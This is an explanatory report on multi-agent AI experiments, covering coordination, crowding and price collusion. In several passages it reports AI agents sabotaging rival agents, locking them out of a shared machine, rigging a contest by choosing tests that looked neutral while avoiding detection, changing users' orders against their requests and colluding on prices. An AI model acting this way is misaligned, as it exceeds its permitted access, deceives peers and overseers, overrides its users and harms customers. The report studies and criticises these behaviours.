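Agents with the same goal can still neglect information that only one of them has. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four Claude agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own that together favoured the better one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on the other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

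The clinic's agents generally did better without sending each other messages. On the runs that both kinds of team completed, silent Opus 5 teams succeeded with 81.0% of patients and communicating ones with 69.5%. GPT-5.6-terra was the only model whose communicating teams did better, by about three points. The silent agents could still read the patient notes and the calendar, which every agent could write to. A common record may serve agents better than conversation when it already contains most of what they need. Agents sharing the compute budget could see a display of running jobs but not why each job mattered, and their silent teams did disastrously.

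Three instructions to every agent raised the teams' success rates above those of their coordinators. Before offering an urgent patient anything other than a same-day visit, an agent had to check that day's bookings for a routine appointment it could move. An agent that heard important news about somebody else's patient had to act on it itself. Every agent also had to book before ending the call. With these instructions, the Opus 5 team's success rate across all 24 scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for its coordinator. The Sonnet 5 team's rate rose from 65.3% to 91.8%, compared with 74.2% for its coordinator.

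The coordinator never received the instructions and might have improved with them as well, since it also failed about one urgent patient in six with Opus 5 and one in four with Sonnet 5. But the original comparison slightly favoured the coordinator, because the researchers had kept only scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could reach 80%. The result shows that separate agents can do this job very well, but not that they would beat a coordinator with equally good instructions.

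### Ordering dinner for a group

In the group-order scenarios, one user's request affects everyone. Darius has coeliac disease, and his notes ask the team not to spend its dinner budget on special gluten-free meals for him. Two plain side dishes are enough. If the agents respect this, dinner for four costs $91.90, just under the $92 limit. If an agent upgrades Darius's meal out of kindness, too little money is left for someone else's.

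The Opus 5 coordinator honoured such requests in 88% of runs, and the communicating team did so in 44%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 75% and 37%, and silent teams rarely honoured a request. The coordinator also did better in the nine scenarios where the request concerned someone's safety, such as a request to eat early because of a medication schedule.

Agents often failed to honour a request because they paid before reading it. In at least 94% of the team runs that ended in an order or a booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it. But agents received messages only at the start of a new turn, and many paid before then. Only 47–67% of the agents that placed an order or booking had received the request by the time they paid. Those that had received it honoured it 56–68% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 19–36% for those that hadn't.

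Agents also changed orders against the user's request in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of runs. One run with Sonnet 5 contained 519 such changes. In more than half of the runs with Claude models, an agent made an unfounded claim about a person, according to a Claude model acting as judge. These behaviours would annoy users, but the researchers did not establish that they caused the lower success rate.

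House rules helped somewhat. One barred agents from changing another person's items without the agreement of that person's agent, and another barred them from paying until everyone had something in the order. With these rules, Opus 5 teams honoured 58% of requests and Sonnet 5 teams 61%, still well below their coordinators' rates. More than 90% of the changes agents made to other people's items against the request still came before any message from the owner's agent.

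A restriction in the ordering software worked better. When the researchers repeated failed runs without changes, Opus 5 got the right result 45.5% of the time and Sonnet 5 got it 30.3% of the time. When the software blocked payment until the paying agent had read its messages, the figures rose to 73.1% and 62.3%. Putting one agent in charge of payment made almost no difference, because that agent could still pay too early.

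### Separate agents or missing procedures

People who share a clinic calendar have rules about who may move an appointment, and someone to ask when the rules don't cover a case. The teams in these experiments often started without clear rules, and when the researchers supplied the right rule, much or all of the gap disappeared. This is good evidence that missing procedures were to blame, and that agents can serve a group well even when they have different users.

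But the coordinator managed without most of these procedures. It had every request in one place, so it could compare them without asking anyone, and no other agent could pay while a message waited. Separate agents needed a way to rank requests, a way to pass on facts and a check before the final step. The right remedy also depended on the task. Appointing a lead rescued the compute budget, did nothing for the dinner orders and, without guidance, made the hardest release-queue scenario worse. Separate agents therefore need someone with authority over the shared resource to set up suitable procedures in advance. A clinic manager or an ordering platform has that authority, but there may be no one to appoint a lead when strangers' assistants meet on a system that nobody has set up for them.

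Some of the loss would probably occur even if all the agents worked for one person. Lin (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, gave six multi-agent set-ups and a single agent the same tools and tested them on ten benchmarks of reasoning, coding and tool use. The agents had no competing users, yet at most one of the six set-ups did better than the single agent, and the other five trailed it by 2.56 to 11.29 points. However, the model was GPT-4.1, which is now old, and the tasks were ones that a single agent can do alone.

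A well-designed shared workspace can make extra agents worthwhile. In *Agensh* (2026), the share of software tests passed rose from 19.31% with one agent to 28.78% with 128 agents working on a common task. The agents shared files, used separate channels for urgent and ordinary messages, and kept a common log of confirmed facts, failed attempts and claimed tasks. Such a log would have been useful at the clinic, where an agent often could not tell what another had heard. Omar's agent could not have learned from the log alone that it should give up its share of the budget.

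Newer models also handle shared files differently. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents write a computer game together over twelve hours. Agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 changed the same files, ran into conflicts and abandoned much of the work. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on one another's files and still got most of their changes accepted. Assigning roles, or naming one agent chief executive, made little difference, and all the games were bad. Working separately is sensible when a project divides neatly, but agents whose users share one compute budget can't avoid one another this way.

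A coordinator has weaknesses that *Worse Together* did not measure. It has to read everyone's private information, which in the dinner scenario included Darius's medical notes, and decide what it may use or reveal. It also needs a rule for choosing between users. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that models trained to serve one user have no such rule, so they may side with whoever writes most assertively. The users in the compute scenarios were unusually frank. Omar called his own jobs routine, and Rosa volunteered to wait. Once people learned that the coordinator favoured urgent work, many would call their own work urgent. Separate agents would face the same exaggeration, but a coordinator that believed the exaggerated claims could misallocate the whole budget in one decision. A single agent that decides for everybody also holds a lot of power over them, which is an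 objection however well it does the work.

On this evidence, a coordinator looks like the better starting point for colleagues who share an employer and a budget, though separate agents under clear priorities also look workable. Members of the public whose assistants come from different companies can't easily hand everything to a single assistant, so they depend much more on the platform where their agents meet.

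### Three agents with incompatible orders

Most requests in *Worse Together* allowed some compromise; Darius's colleagues, for example, could all have had dinner. In August 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which the orders could not be reconciled. Its researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and told them to rewrite a program on a fourth machine, each in a different programming language. Only one version could end up in use. The agents had four hours and did not know about one another at first. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times for each of several models.

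All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They seldom began by considering that somebody else had also received a legitimate order. They sabotaged one another and protected their own work by increasingly aggressive means, disrupting one another's programs, disguising their own and cutting off rivals' access to the machine. The agents were at least partly aware of the harm. One running on Mythos Preview considered locking the others out, noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", and weighed that against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable.

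Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all of them agreed to a truce, or the conflict went on until time ran out. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

Truces became possible when the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not enemies. Many then removed their malicious code, left written apologies and asked for a person to step in. The Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, so greater ability did not simply make the agents more peaceful. A more capable agent can also lock others out sooner. Counting the truces at the end of four hours leaves out the damage the agents did before reaching them, which in a working company could include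 an outage or lost files.

Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the experiment, but gives no details. The set-up was harsh because the agents had administrator rights over the same machine and no user was there to answer questions. An ordinary company would have fewer such clashes and could limit what each agent may change. The three agents were copies of one model, which may have helped them understand each other. We can't tell from the results whether a Mythos 5 agent would reach a truce with a Sonnet 4.6 agent that kept fighting, or with another developer's agent.

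Limits on access would have prevented most of the sabotage, but they would not have settled which language to use, and they would not suit every shared resource. If each agent in the compute scenario could stop only its own user's jobs, no other user's agent could interfere with Nadia's, but Omar's jobs could be stopped only if his own agent volunteered to do it.

### Truces that cost users

The three orders were incompatible, so at most one user could get what they had asked for. Even after a truce, somebody has to decide which user that will be. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents decided it themselves by holding a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent that had to use Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and it took care not to be caught choosing them for that reason. In the example Anthropic describes, Rust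 won, and the losing agents accepted the result, handed over the program and dropped their users' instructions.

The agents kept their agreement, and the shared system worked again. But their users may have had good reasons that a speed test doesn't measure. A team that has to maintain the program for years might want the language its members already know, even if the program runs a little more slowly. None of the users had agreed to a contest or to the choice of tests.

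Anthropic counts any settlement that all three agents accepted as a truce, so the 98% measures how often they made peace, not how well they served anyone. The contest counts as a truce, and so do the runs in which agents stopped, explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene. Those runs are much better for the users, who can still choose between the orders they gave.

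## Crowding when many agents reason alike

The agents that fought over a programming language had incompatible orders, but agents can also get in each other's way when their users all want the same harmless thing and none takes more than a fair share. A driver gets home early if her assistant notices that the back road is clear and sends her that way, but if every driver's assistant does the same, the back road jams and the main road empties. In an anti-coordination problem like this, advice that is good for one agent fails when all of them follow it.

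Crowding gets worse the more the agents' choices tend to match. Suppose 50 drivers each toss a coin to choose between two roads. On average 25 take each road, and the actual number is typically three or four above or below that. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, show that correlation multiplies the variance of the total, which is the square of this typical difference, by 1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*. Here *N* is the number of agents and *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' choices, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are always the same. If the 50 drivers' choices instead have a *ρ* of 0.2, the factor is 10.8, and the typical difference grows from 3.5 drivers to 11.6. Each driver still takes each road half the time, so watching one driver would not reveal the problem.

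### One warning on two roads

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested agents in a commuting game with two identical roads. If *n* of *N* commuters use a road, the journey takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes, so an even split gives everyone 60 minutes. When 47 of 50 commuters use one road, their journey takes 95.2 minutes. If one of them switched, the other road would have four users and take 26.4 minutes.

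In the main experiment, all 50 agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, without reasoning. Each agent knew which road it had taken and how long the trip took on each of the past five days, and it received a daily broadcast. The researchers tried four broadcasts, with ten runs of 60 rounds for each.

| Daily broadcast | Average journey | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Nearly everyone changed roads every day |
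| Yesterday's time on both roads | 71 minutes | About 70% chose the road that had been quieter |
| The name of the quieter road | 64 minutes | The agents split fairly evenly |
| The name, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to it | 95 minutes | About 96% stayed on the other road |

Choosing roads by coin toss would have given a travel time of 60.8 minutes. The warning did so much damage because each agent apparently expected the others to move to the recommended road, and so avoided it. That road stayed empty, so the next day's broadcast recommended it again. This was not a Nash equilibrium, since any agent on the crowded road could have saved over an hour by switching alone, but none of the ten groups had broken the pattern by round 100.

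Warning only some of the agents worked much better. In groups of 20, the average journey took 71 minutes when every agent received yesterday's times, 95 when every agent received the warning, and 65 when five received the warning and the rest received the times. About 70% of agents that see the times choose the quieter road, compared with about 4% of those that see the warning. If three in ten get the warning, the share on the quieter road should be roughly 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.04, or 50%. A traffic service could spread drivers out by sending them different messages, but it would have to know how the assistants respond to each message and adjust the share of drivers who get each one whenever a popular assistant changed its model.

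The warning lengthened journeys for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash too, but only by about three and five minutes, and neither got stuck on one road. GPT-5.4 mini also did better with reasoning switched on, averaging 70 to 75 minutes after the warning. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, on its default reasoning setting, got stuck even without a warning and averaged 92 minutes. All the prompts told agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this second-guessing.

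### When people share the roads with agents

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in groups of 20, with a bonus for short journeys. They averaged 62 minutes whether they saw the times or the warning. GPT-5.4 mini groups of the same size averaged 73 minutes with the times and 96 with the warning. The people differed more from one another than the agents did. Some consistently took the recommended road and others consistently avoided it, so their choices largely balanced out. As far as the study shows, they were no better than the agents at predicting the crowd.

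Another 240 people then played in mixed groups of 20, where everyone received the warning. They knew that some players were AI agents but not how many.

| Agents | People | Agents' average | People's average | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 10 | 67 minutes | 57 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 15 | 5 | 80 minutes | 44 minutes | 71 minutes |

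The agents kept avoiding the recommended road, and people increasingly took it. In groups with 15 agents, people were on that road 91% of the time. They did this even though they misjudged how many of the players were agents. When agents made up a quarter of the group, people's average guess was about 63%.

The group averaged 71 minutes, much less than the 96 minutes of an all-agent group, but the agents' journeys took much longer than the people's. If the same thing happened with real assistants, people who delegated their route would sit in traffic while those who chose for themselves travelled faster. Those who delegated might not realise this, since each would see only a slow journey. The five people could not have fixed the problem, because even if all of them took the empty road, the 15 agents would still be together on the other one.

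### When a better model stops being an advantage

In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) examined how much paying for a better model helps a user avoid crowding once competitors have bought the same one. They used the minority game, in which an odd number of players choose side A or side B at the same time. Those on the side with fewer players gain a point, and everyone else loses one.

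In their mathematical model, most players run on an ordinary model and lean slightly towards one side, say A, which they each choose with probability ½ + *ε*. The value of *ε* (epsilon) measures how predictable they are. The remaining players, a share *f* of the total, run on a stronger model that can detect the lean, and each chooses B with probability *q*.

This example uses *ε* = 0.1, *q* = 0.8 and, for simplicity, 100 players. If 10 have the stronger model, about 54 of the 90 ordinary players choose A and 36 choose B. Of the 10 with the stronger model, 8 choose B and 2 choose A. The totals are 56 on A and 44 on B, so B wins, and four-fifths of the players with the stronger model win with it. If 40 players have the stronger model, the totals are 44 on A and 56 on B, so A wins and four-fifths of the players with the stronger model lose.

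The advantage disappears where the two groups cancel out. The ordinary players give A a lead of 2*ε*(1 − *f*) per player in the game, and the others give B a lead of (2*q* − 1)*f*. Setting these equal gives the threshold share:

*f*\* = 2*ε* / (2*ε* + 2*q* − 1)

With the same numbers, the threshold is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. The formula also implies that a stronger model loses its advantage sooner. If *q* rises to 0.9, the threshold falls to 0.2.

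All this assumes that agents on the stronger model "herd", meaning that each reacts to the ordinary players and ignores others like itself. If they could divide themselves optimally between A and B, they would stay ahead whatever their share, by an average of 2*ε*/*f* points per round once past the threshold. But they move at the same time and cannot talk, so an agent cannot know whether it should be one of those that take the losing side.

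### The 11-agent pilot

Chong and colleagues tested which of these happens by mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in groups of 11 agents. The table compares the Pro agents' lead over the Flash-Lite agents, in points per round, with the mathematical model's predictions for herding and for the best possible division.

| Pro agents | Measured | Predicted if they herd | Predicted if they divide |
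|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The measurements are close to the herding predictions. When all 11 agents ran on Pro, the stronger model, they lost 0.40 points each per round, compared with 0.26 for groups of only Flash-Lite. Players who tossed coins would lose about 0.25, so the Pro groups did worse than random play, while the Flash-Lite groups roughly matched it.

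The pilot was very small, with two or three runs per row and 50 scored rounds per run. A lone Pro agent's advantage of +0.11 has a standard error of 0.13, so it could easily be chance. The estimated threshold of 0.13 is close to the predicted 0.14, but the prediction could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.25. The six Pro agents could have lost without detecting any lean. They are a majority of the 11, so if they act alike, they lose whichever side they choose. The pilot supports the claim that copies of one model herd, but it barely tests whether the stronger model was ever better at the game. That question may not matter much to a user, since herding causes the loss.

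### Spare capacity that nobody uses

Agents that reason alike can also leave a resource idle when it has room for them. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 16 agents submit one job each to two simulated servers before a deadline. The larger server could process six jobs per round and the smaller one two. The larger server failed and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed the server as unavailable.

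In one test, the researchers sent every agent to the smaller server for two rounds, then let the 12 with unfinished jobs choose freely. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried the larger server in 1,152 decisions, even though it was working again and half of the agents had just read a reminder that reports were out of date. When the researchers added a 69-word explanation that the server could recover, 58% of Luna agents and 99% of Haiku agents tried it if they also received a more detailed status report. About 1% did when the explanation came with a compact report giving the same capacities.

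Sharing the discovery created the opposite problem. In the final round, nine agents with unfinished jobs learned that a request to the larger server had just succeeded. The two servers could have completed eight of the nine jobs. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly all their requests to the larger server, which completed six jobs while the smaller one sat idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used both servers but favoured the smaller one, and completed only about five jobs. If an agent's eight competitors all choose the larger server, the agent has a two-in-three chance of success there and is certain to succeed at the smaller one. The agents had not been told how many competitors they had, but telling Haiku made no difference.

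When the groups had six unfinished jobs instead of nine, or one more round before the deadline, they lost no work by all choosing the larger server. Habits that look harmless when there is slack can therefore cause failures when there is more work or less time.

Crowding on shared infrastructure was much more extreme in one of Anthropic's August 2026 experiments. Agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. This was partly a social dilemma, since asking often helps an agent's own job at the expense of others. But the agents also arrived at the same tactic independently, so there was no patient group whose requests could get through. In another experiment, 30 agents started work on a game at the same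 time, and 18 of them gave their separate copies of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and developers, but still less than people do.

### Whether smarter agents make crowding worse

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a rule for when sophisticated agents help. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. When it had room for less than about half the agents, mixing models and letting agents learn made overload more frequent, with more agents turning up than the resource could serve. Above about half, the same features brought overload close to zero. Johnson therefore advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to run identical cheap software on all the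 cars, and a city with five stations to invest in varied models that learn.

The experiment doesn't support that advice. The models were tiny, with 124 to 410 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and included GPT-2, from 2019. Each model predicted the next digit in a list of past attendance figures without reasoning about the problem. Separate code turned the prediction into a probability and used it to make a random choice. Johnson argues that small devices without an internet connection will run models of this size. That may be so, but we can't learn much from these models about assistants like Muse or Dots.

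The comparison with "identical" agents is a bigger problem. The population that did best under scarcity was a calculation for seven independent coin tosses, not a group of copies of a language model. Each toss was weighted so that expected demand exactly matched capacity. With two charging stations, for example, each car would try to charge with probability 2/7. Cheap identical software would not behave like this unless somebody gave it the right probability and a separate source of randomness for every car. When Johnson added learning to identical agents, they did worst under scarcity.

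Counting only overloads also overstates how well the sophisticated agents do when capacity is plentiful. Coin tosses weighted to fill all five charging stations on average would overload them about 36% of the time. In Johnson's most sophisticated population, only three or four agents typically used the resource even when there was room for more, which avoided overload but left stations empty. If demand stays near half the population whatever the capacity, the switch from harm to benefit when capacity is about half the population may reflect little more than whether capacity exceeds that demand.

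Mori and Johnson used larger commercial models in a version of the El Farol problem, named after a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't too full. In groups of four with room for two, the bar was overcrowded in 72.5% of rounds with the larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 53.8% with smaller ones. If each agent had decided by tossing a coin, the bar would have been overcrowded 31.25% of the time.

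Johnson cites this as confirmation that more capable models do worse. But capacity was half the population, where Johnson's own results show little difference between simple and sophisticated agents, so the El Farol study does not test the proposed rule. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their runs also differed in the agents' personalities and in how much randomness the researchers added. In groups of three with room for one, changing personality alone raised overcrowding from 25% of the time for agents told to be cautious to 89% for agents told to be optimistic. The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. In its four-agent runs with large models, 19 of 20 agents fall into a category whose members contributed to overcrowding in about a fifth of rounds on average. If these are the runs with 72.5% overcrowding, the agents must have contributed to it in more than half of rounds on average.

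The two studies show that agents can coordinate worse than if they had chosen at random with well-calibrated odds, but not that intelligence is the cause. In the road game, reasoning reduced crowding for one model, while agents using a newer model that reasoned by default kept choosing the same road. In each case, the result depended on which option the model favoured and how many other agents favoured it too.

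### Whether a mix of models would help

If copies crowd together because they think alike, an obvious remedy is for people to use different models. The best evidence on this comes from *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), which asked 301 people and 16 language models 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a flower. Some only had to give a valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner's answer, and some had to give a different answer from their partner's. The table shows how often two answers matched.

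| Pair | Any valid answer | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of a model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Using different models removed most of the unwanted agreement, although people still did better. Telling one of these models, which date from 2024 and 2025, that its partner was an identical copy lowered agreement by only two percentage points. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) likewise found that copies did well in games that reward the same choice and poorly in games that require different ones, and that information about their shared identity did not help. Even if both copies conclude that one of them should give way, they have no way to decide which.

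Variety can also help where nothing is in short supply. In a worked example by Ballestero and colleagues, two employers use agents to screen the same applicants. If both agents rely on CVs, 69% of each firm's recruits are highly productive. If one relies on CVs and the other on reference letters, the figure is 73%, because the two firms no longer make the same mistakes.

Mixing models is less promising when there are only two options and every model tends to choose the same one. After the warning in the road game, only about 13% of Claude and Gemini agents and 4% of GPT agents took the recommended road. If a mixed group had equal numbers of each and they chose at the same rates, about 10% would take it, and the average journey would still take at least 86 minutes. The agents might adapt to one another, but Ezaki and colleagues did not test mixed groups.

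Models from different companies can share arbitrary habits. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked agents to decide whether to join an activity, when ideally a third of them would. Each agent had a long code of letters and digits as its identifier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini Flash models often treated the code as a number and joined if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When given the same codes, Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice 91–95% of the time, compared with 53% expected by chance. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent choices, and because there are few providers, most users will share a model with many others anyway.

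### Whether private randomness would help

Coin tosses do well in nearly all these experiments, which suggests giving each agent its own source of randomness. This works if the agents use it. When each agent in a group of four received a private random number in the identifier experiment, the groups did about as well as independent coin tosses with the right odds. When all four received the same identifier, 91% of Sol groups and 88% of Gemini 3.8 Flash groups were unanimous, although the average participation rate was still about right. When Ezaki and colleagues told agents with a shared identifier to choose at random and independently of one another, 61% of Sol groups and 69% of Gemini groups were still unanimous.

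Giving every agent a different identifier is not always enough either. Many computer systems use identifiers that begin with the time of creation. Identifiers created in the same millisecond differ only in their later digits, and the early digits currently make them small numbers. When agents had identifiers of this kind, about 95% took part instead of a third.

The server experiment separated the effect of having any number from the effect of having a different number from the other agents. Groups of nine Sol agents completed an average of 6.00 jobs without numbers, 5.12 when all nine had the same number and 7.25 when each had its own. Gemini also improved to 7.25 with different numbers. But Haiku still sent every request to the larger server, and Luna almost every request, because neither made much use of a number without instructions. When agents were told to use the smaller server if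 their number was below 0.22 and the larger one otherwise, both Sol and Haiku reached 7.46. In the minority game, private numbers made the Pro agents' choices less alike in two of three mixed groups but did not restore their advantage, and few of their choices appeared to follow the number.

The right amount of randomness also depends on how many others use the same model. If half the players in the minority game with *ε* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.8 have the stronger model, each of them would have to replace more than two-thirds of their decisions with coin tosses to avoid tipping their side into the majority. An assistant rarely knows its model's market share, so a developer might have to set the rate of coin tosses and keep updating it. The benefit of having the stronger model shrinks as its share approaches 100%.

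This remedy has the advantage that agents have little reason to cheat. If every driver tosses a coin to choose a road, no driver gains by choosing deliberately, whereas an agent that contributes to a public good always does better by stopping. Ezaki and colleagues calculate that nine self-interested agents would complete 7.29 jobs if each chose the larger server with a probability that none could gain by changing, compared with 7.40 for the best possible independent random choices. Crowding of this kind should therefore be easier to fix than overfishing, since nobody has to enforce the solution.

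Randomness still wastes some capacity, because chance sometimes sends too many agents to one place. A platform that receives every request could complete all eight jobs by assigning the places itself. A platform that only lists the options could use ordinary code to show each assistant a different random order. Language models tend to choose options that appear early in a list, so this would probably spread their choices even if the assistants did not follow instructions to randomise. Two assistants choosing between two restaurants with one table left each would still compete for the same table half the time, unless the platform held a table for each of them.

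## Price collusion between agents

Shops that sell the same thing can make more money, at their customers' expense, if they all charge the same high price. Shops have long been able to arrange this in secret, and in many countries the managers who do so risk prison. Pricing agents raise a further problem because they may collude tacitly without their owners knowing. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. The competitive level is the price they would charge if each considered only today's profit.

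### When a high price can last

Suppose two shops sell the same kettle. It costs each of them £20, and 100 customers a day will pay up to £30. If both shops charge £30, each sells 50 kettles and makes £500 profit a day. A shop that drops to £29.99 gets all 100 customers and makes almost £1,000 a day, but only until the other shop notices. If the two then undercut each other down to £20, neither makes any profit from then on.

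Whether the cut pays depends on how much the shop values later profits. The discount factor, written *δ* (delta), is the value now of £1 of profit in the next period, so 0.9 means that tomorrow's pound counts as 90p today. A shop that keeps to the high price for ever earns the collusive profit divided by (1 − *δ*). A shop that cuts earns the deviation profit once and the competitive profit in every later period. Keeping to the high price is at least as good if:

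*δ* ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)

For the two shops, the right-hand side is (1,000 − 500) / (1,000 − 0), or 0.5. If ten shops share the customers, each makes only £100 a day at £30, while a shop that undercuts the rest still makes almost £1,000. The threshold is then 900 / 1,000, or 0.9. Collusion gets harder with more sellers because each has a smaller profit to lose.

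Fast repricing makes the condition much easier to meet. At an interest rate of 10% a year, *δ* is about 0.91 if rivals take a year to respond to a cut and about 0.9997 if they respond the next day. At 0.9997, even a thousand equal sellers would satisfy the condition. But sellers also have to settle on a price without discussing it, notice one another's cuts and withstand new competitors. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the same theory also allows prices to stay competitive. The theory shows which outcomes could last, but only experiments or market data can show which one a particular pricing program reaches.

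### Learning programs before language models

In the best-known early experiment, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) showed that two pricing programs could learn to keep prices high without being told to. The programs used Q-learning, which tries out prices and keeps a running score of how profitable each has been in each situation. Schildknecht rewrote the experiment's code in another programming language and got the same result (*Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, 2026). The sellers' profits ended 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The programs also learned to answer a price cut with a price war and then return to the high price.

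Real shops had reasons not to use such programs, which needed long and costly training and were easy for competitors to exploit. Other learning methods also behave differently. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning programs in every combination, in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings that did not involve the UCB method were near the competitive price. Pairs that learned only from their own profits often needed hundreds of thousands of periods to get there. A shop that changed its prices every hour would take more than eleven years to complete 100,000 periods, so customers might wait a long time for competitive prices.

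### Two prompts for GPT-4

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. The firms sold similar products, and some customers preferred one or the other. In each period, each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profit for the past 100 periods. It then wrote plans that it could read in the next period, and set a price. The agents could not send messages, and neither was told that its competitor was a program.

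Both versions of the prompt told the agent to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. The first also told it to "not take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged it to experiment and reminded it that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeats the experiment and reports that, if a unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price in this market is 1.47 and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.93.

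In 21 runs per prompt, GPT-4 priced above the competitive level with both prompts, but the first led to much higher prices, sometimes above 1.93, and to total profits close to a monopolist's. The second prompt's reminder about undercutting apparently made agents take the effect of lower prices into account more often. It did not give them new information, since agents with the first prompt also answered, when asked, that lower prices sell more.

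A shopkeeper could easily write the first prompt in good faith. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether using it to set prices would lead them into collusion, it answered that it would not.

The agents' written plans suggest that trying to avoid price wars was one cause of the higher prices. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers also went back to early points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, which raised its next price by 0.039 on average. This effect was small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices, and such sentences were rare, at fewer than 3 in every 1,000.

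Fish and colleagues found that a newer model, GPT-5.2, also priced above the competitive level when it reasoned at length. Garra's repeat with DeepSeek-V3.1 produced a weaker result. Prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt but only 29% with the second, where the average price was below that level. The wording of the prompt therefore affected prices for DeepSeek, as it had for GPT-4.

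### Three to eight sellers with a private channel

Agents that can talk to each other can agree on prices instead of guessing what the others will do. In August 2026 Anthropic described a pricing game in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale cost and were each told to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. This is explicit rather than tacit collusion, as in a conventional cartel, except that the members are software agents.

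Anthropic then removed every means of direct communication. The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings, and Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Matching prices aren't enough to show collusion, because sellers with the same costs and the same product would also end up with identical prices if they competed as hard as they could, as the two kettle shops do at £20. Telling collusion from competition requires knowing how far the matched price stayed above the wholesale cost, and Anthropic's account doesn't include that figure. The evidence from the private channel is stronger, because the agents wrote down what they were doing.

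### How differences between sellers affect prices

Most of these experiments give every seller the same model and the same instructions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether high prices persist when sellers differ, as real competitors do. The agents ran on versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The researchers made agents patient or impatient by changing how far ahead the prompt told them to maximise profit. They also varied how much each agent could see of its rivals' past prices.

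| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | about 0% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| One agent with more data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
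| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The first few rows fit the formula. An impatient seller has a low *δ*, so it gains more from a cut today than it loses from a price war later. A seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't reliably tell when to retaliate. The rise to 36% with three sellers looks odd beside the later fall, but it may partly reflect a lower starting point, since an extra seller lowers the competitive price. Models of different sizes stayed at high prices because the larger one set the price and the smaller one followed.

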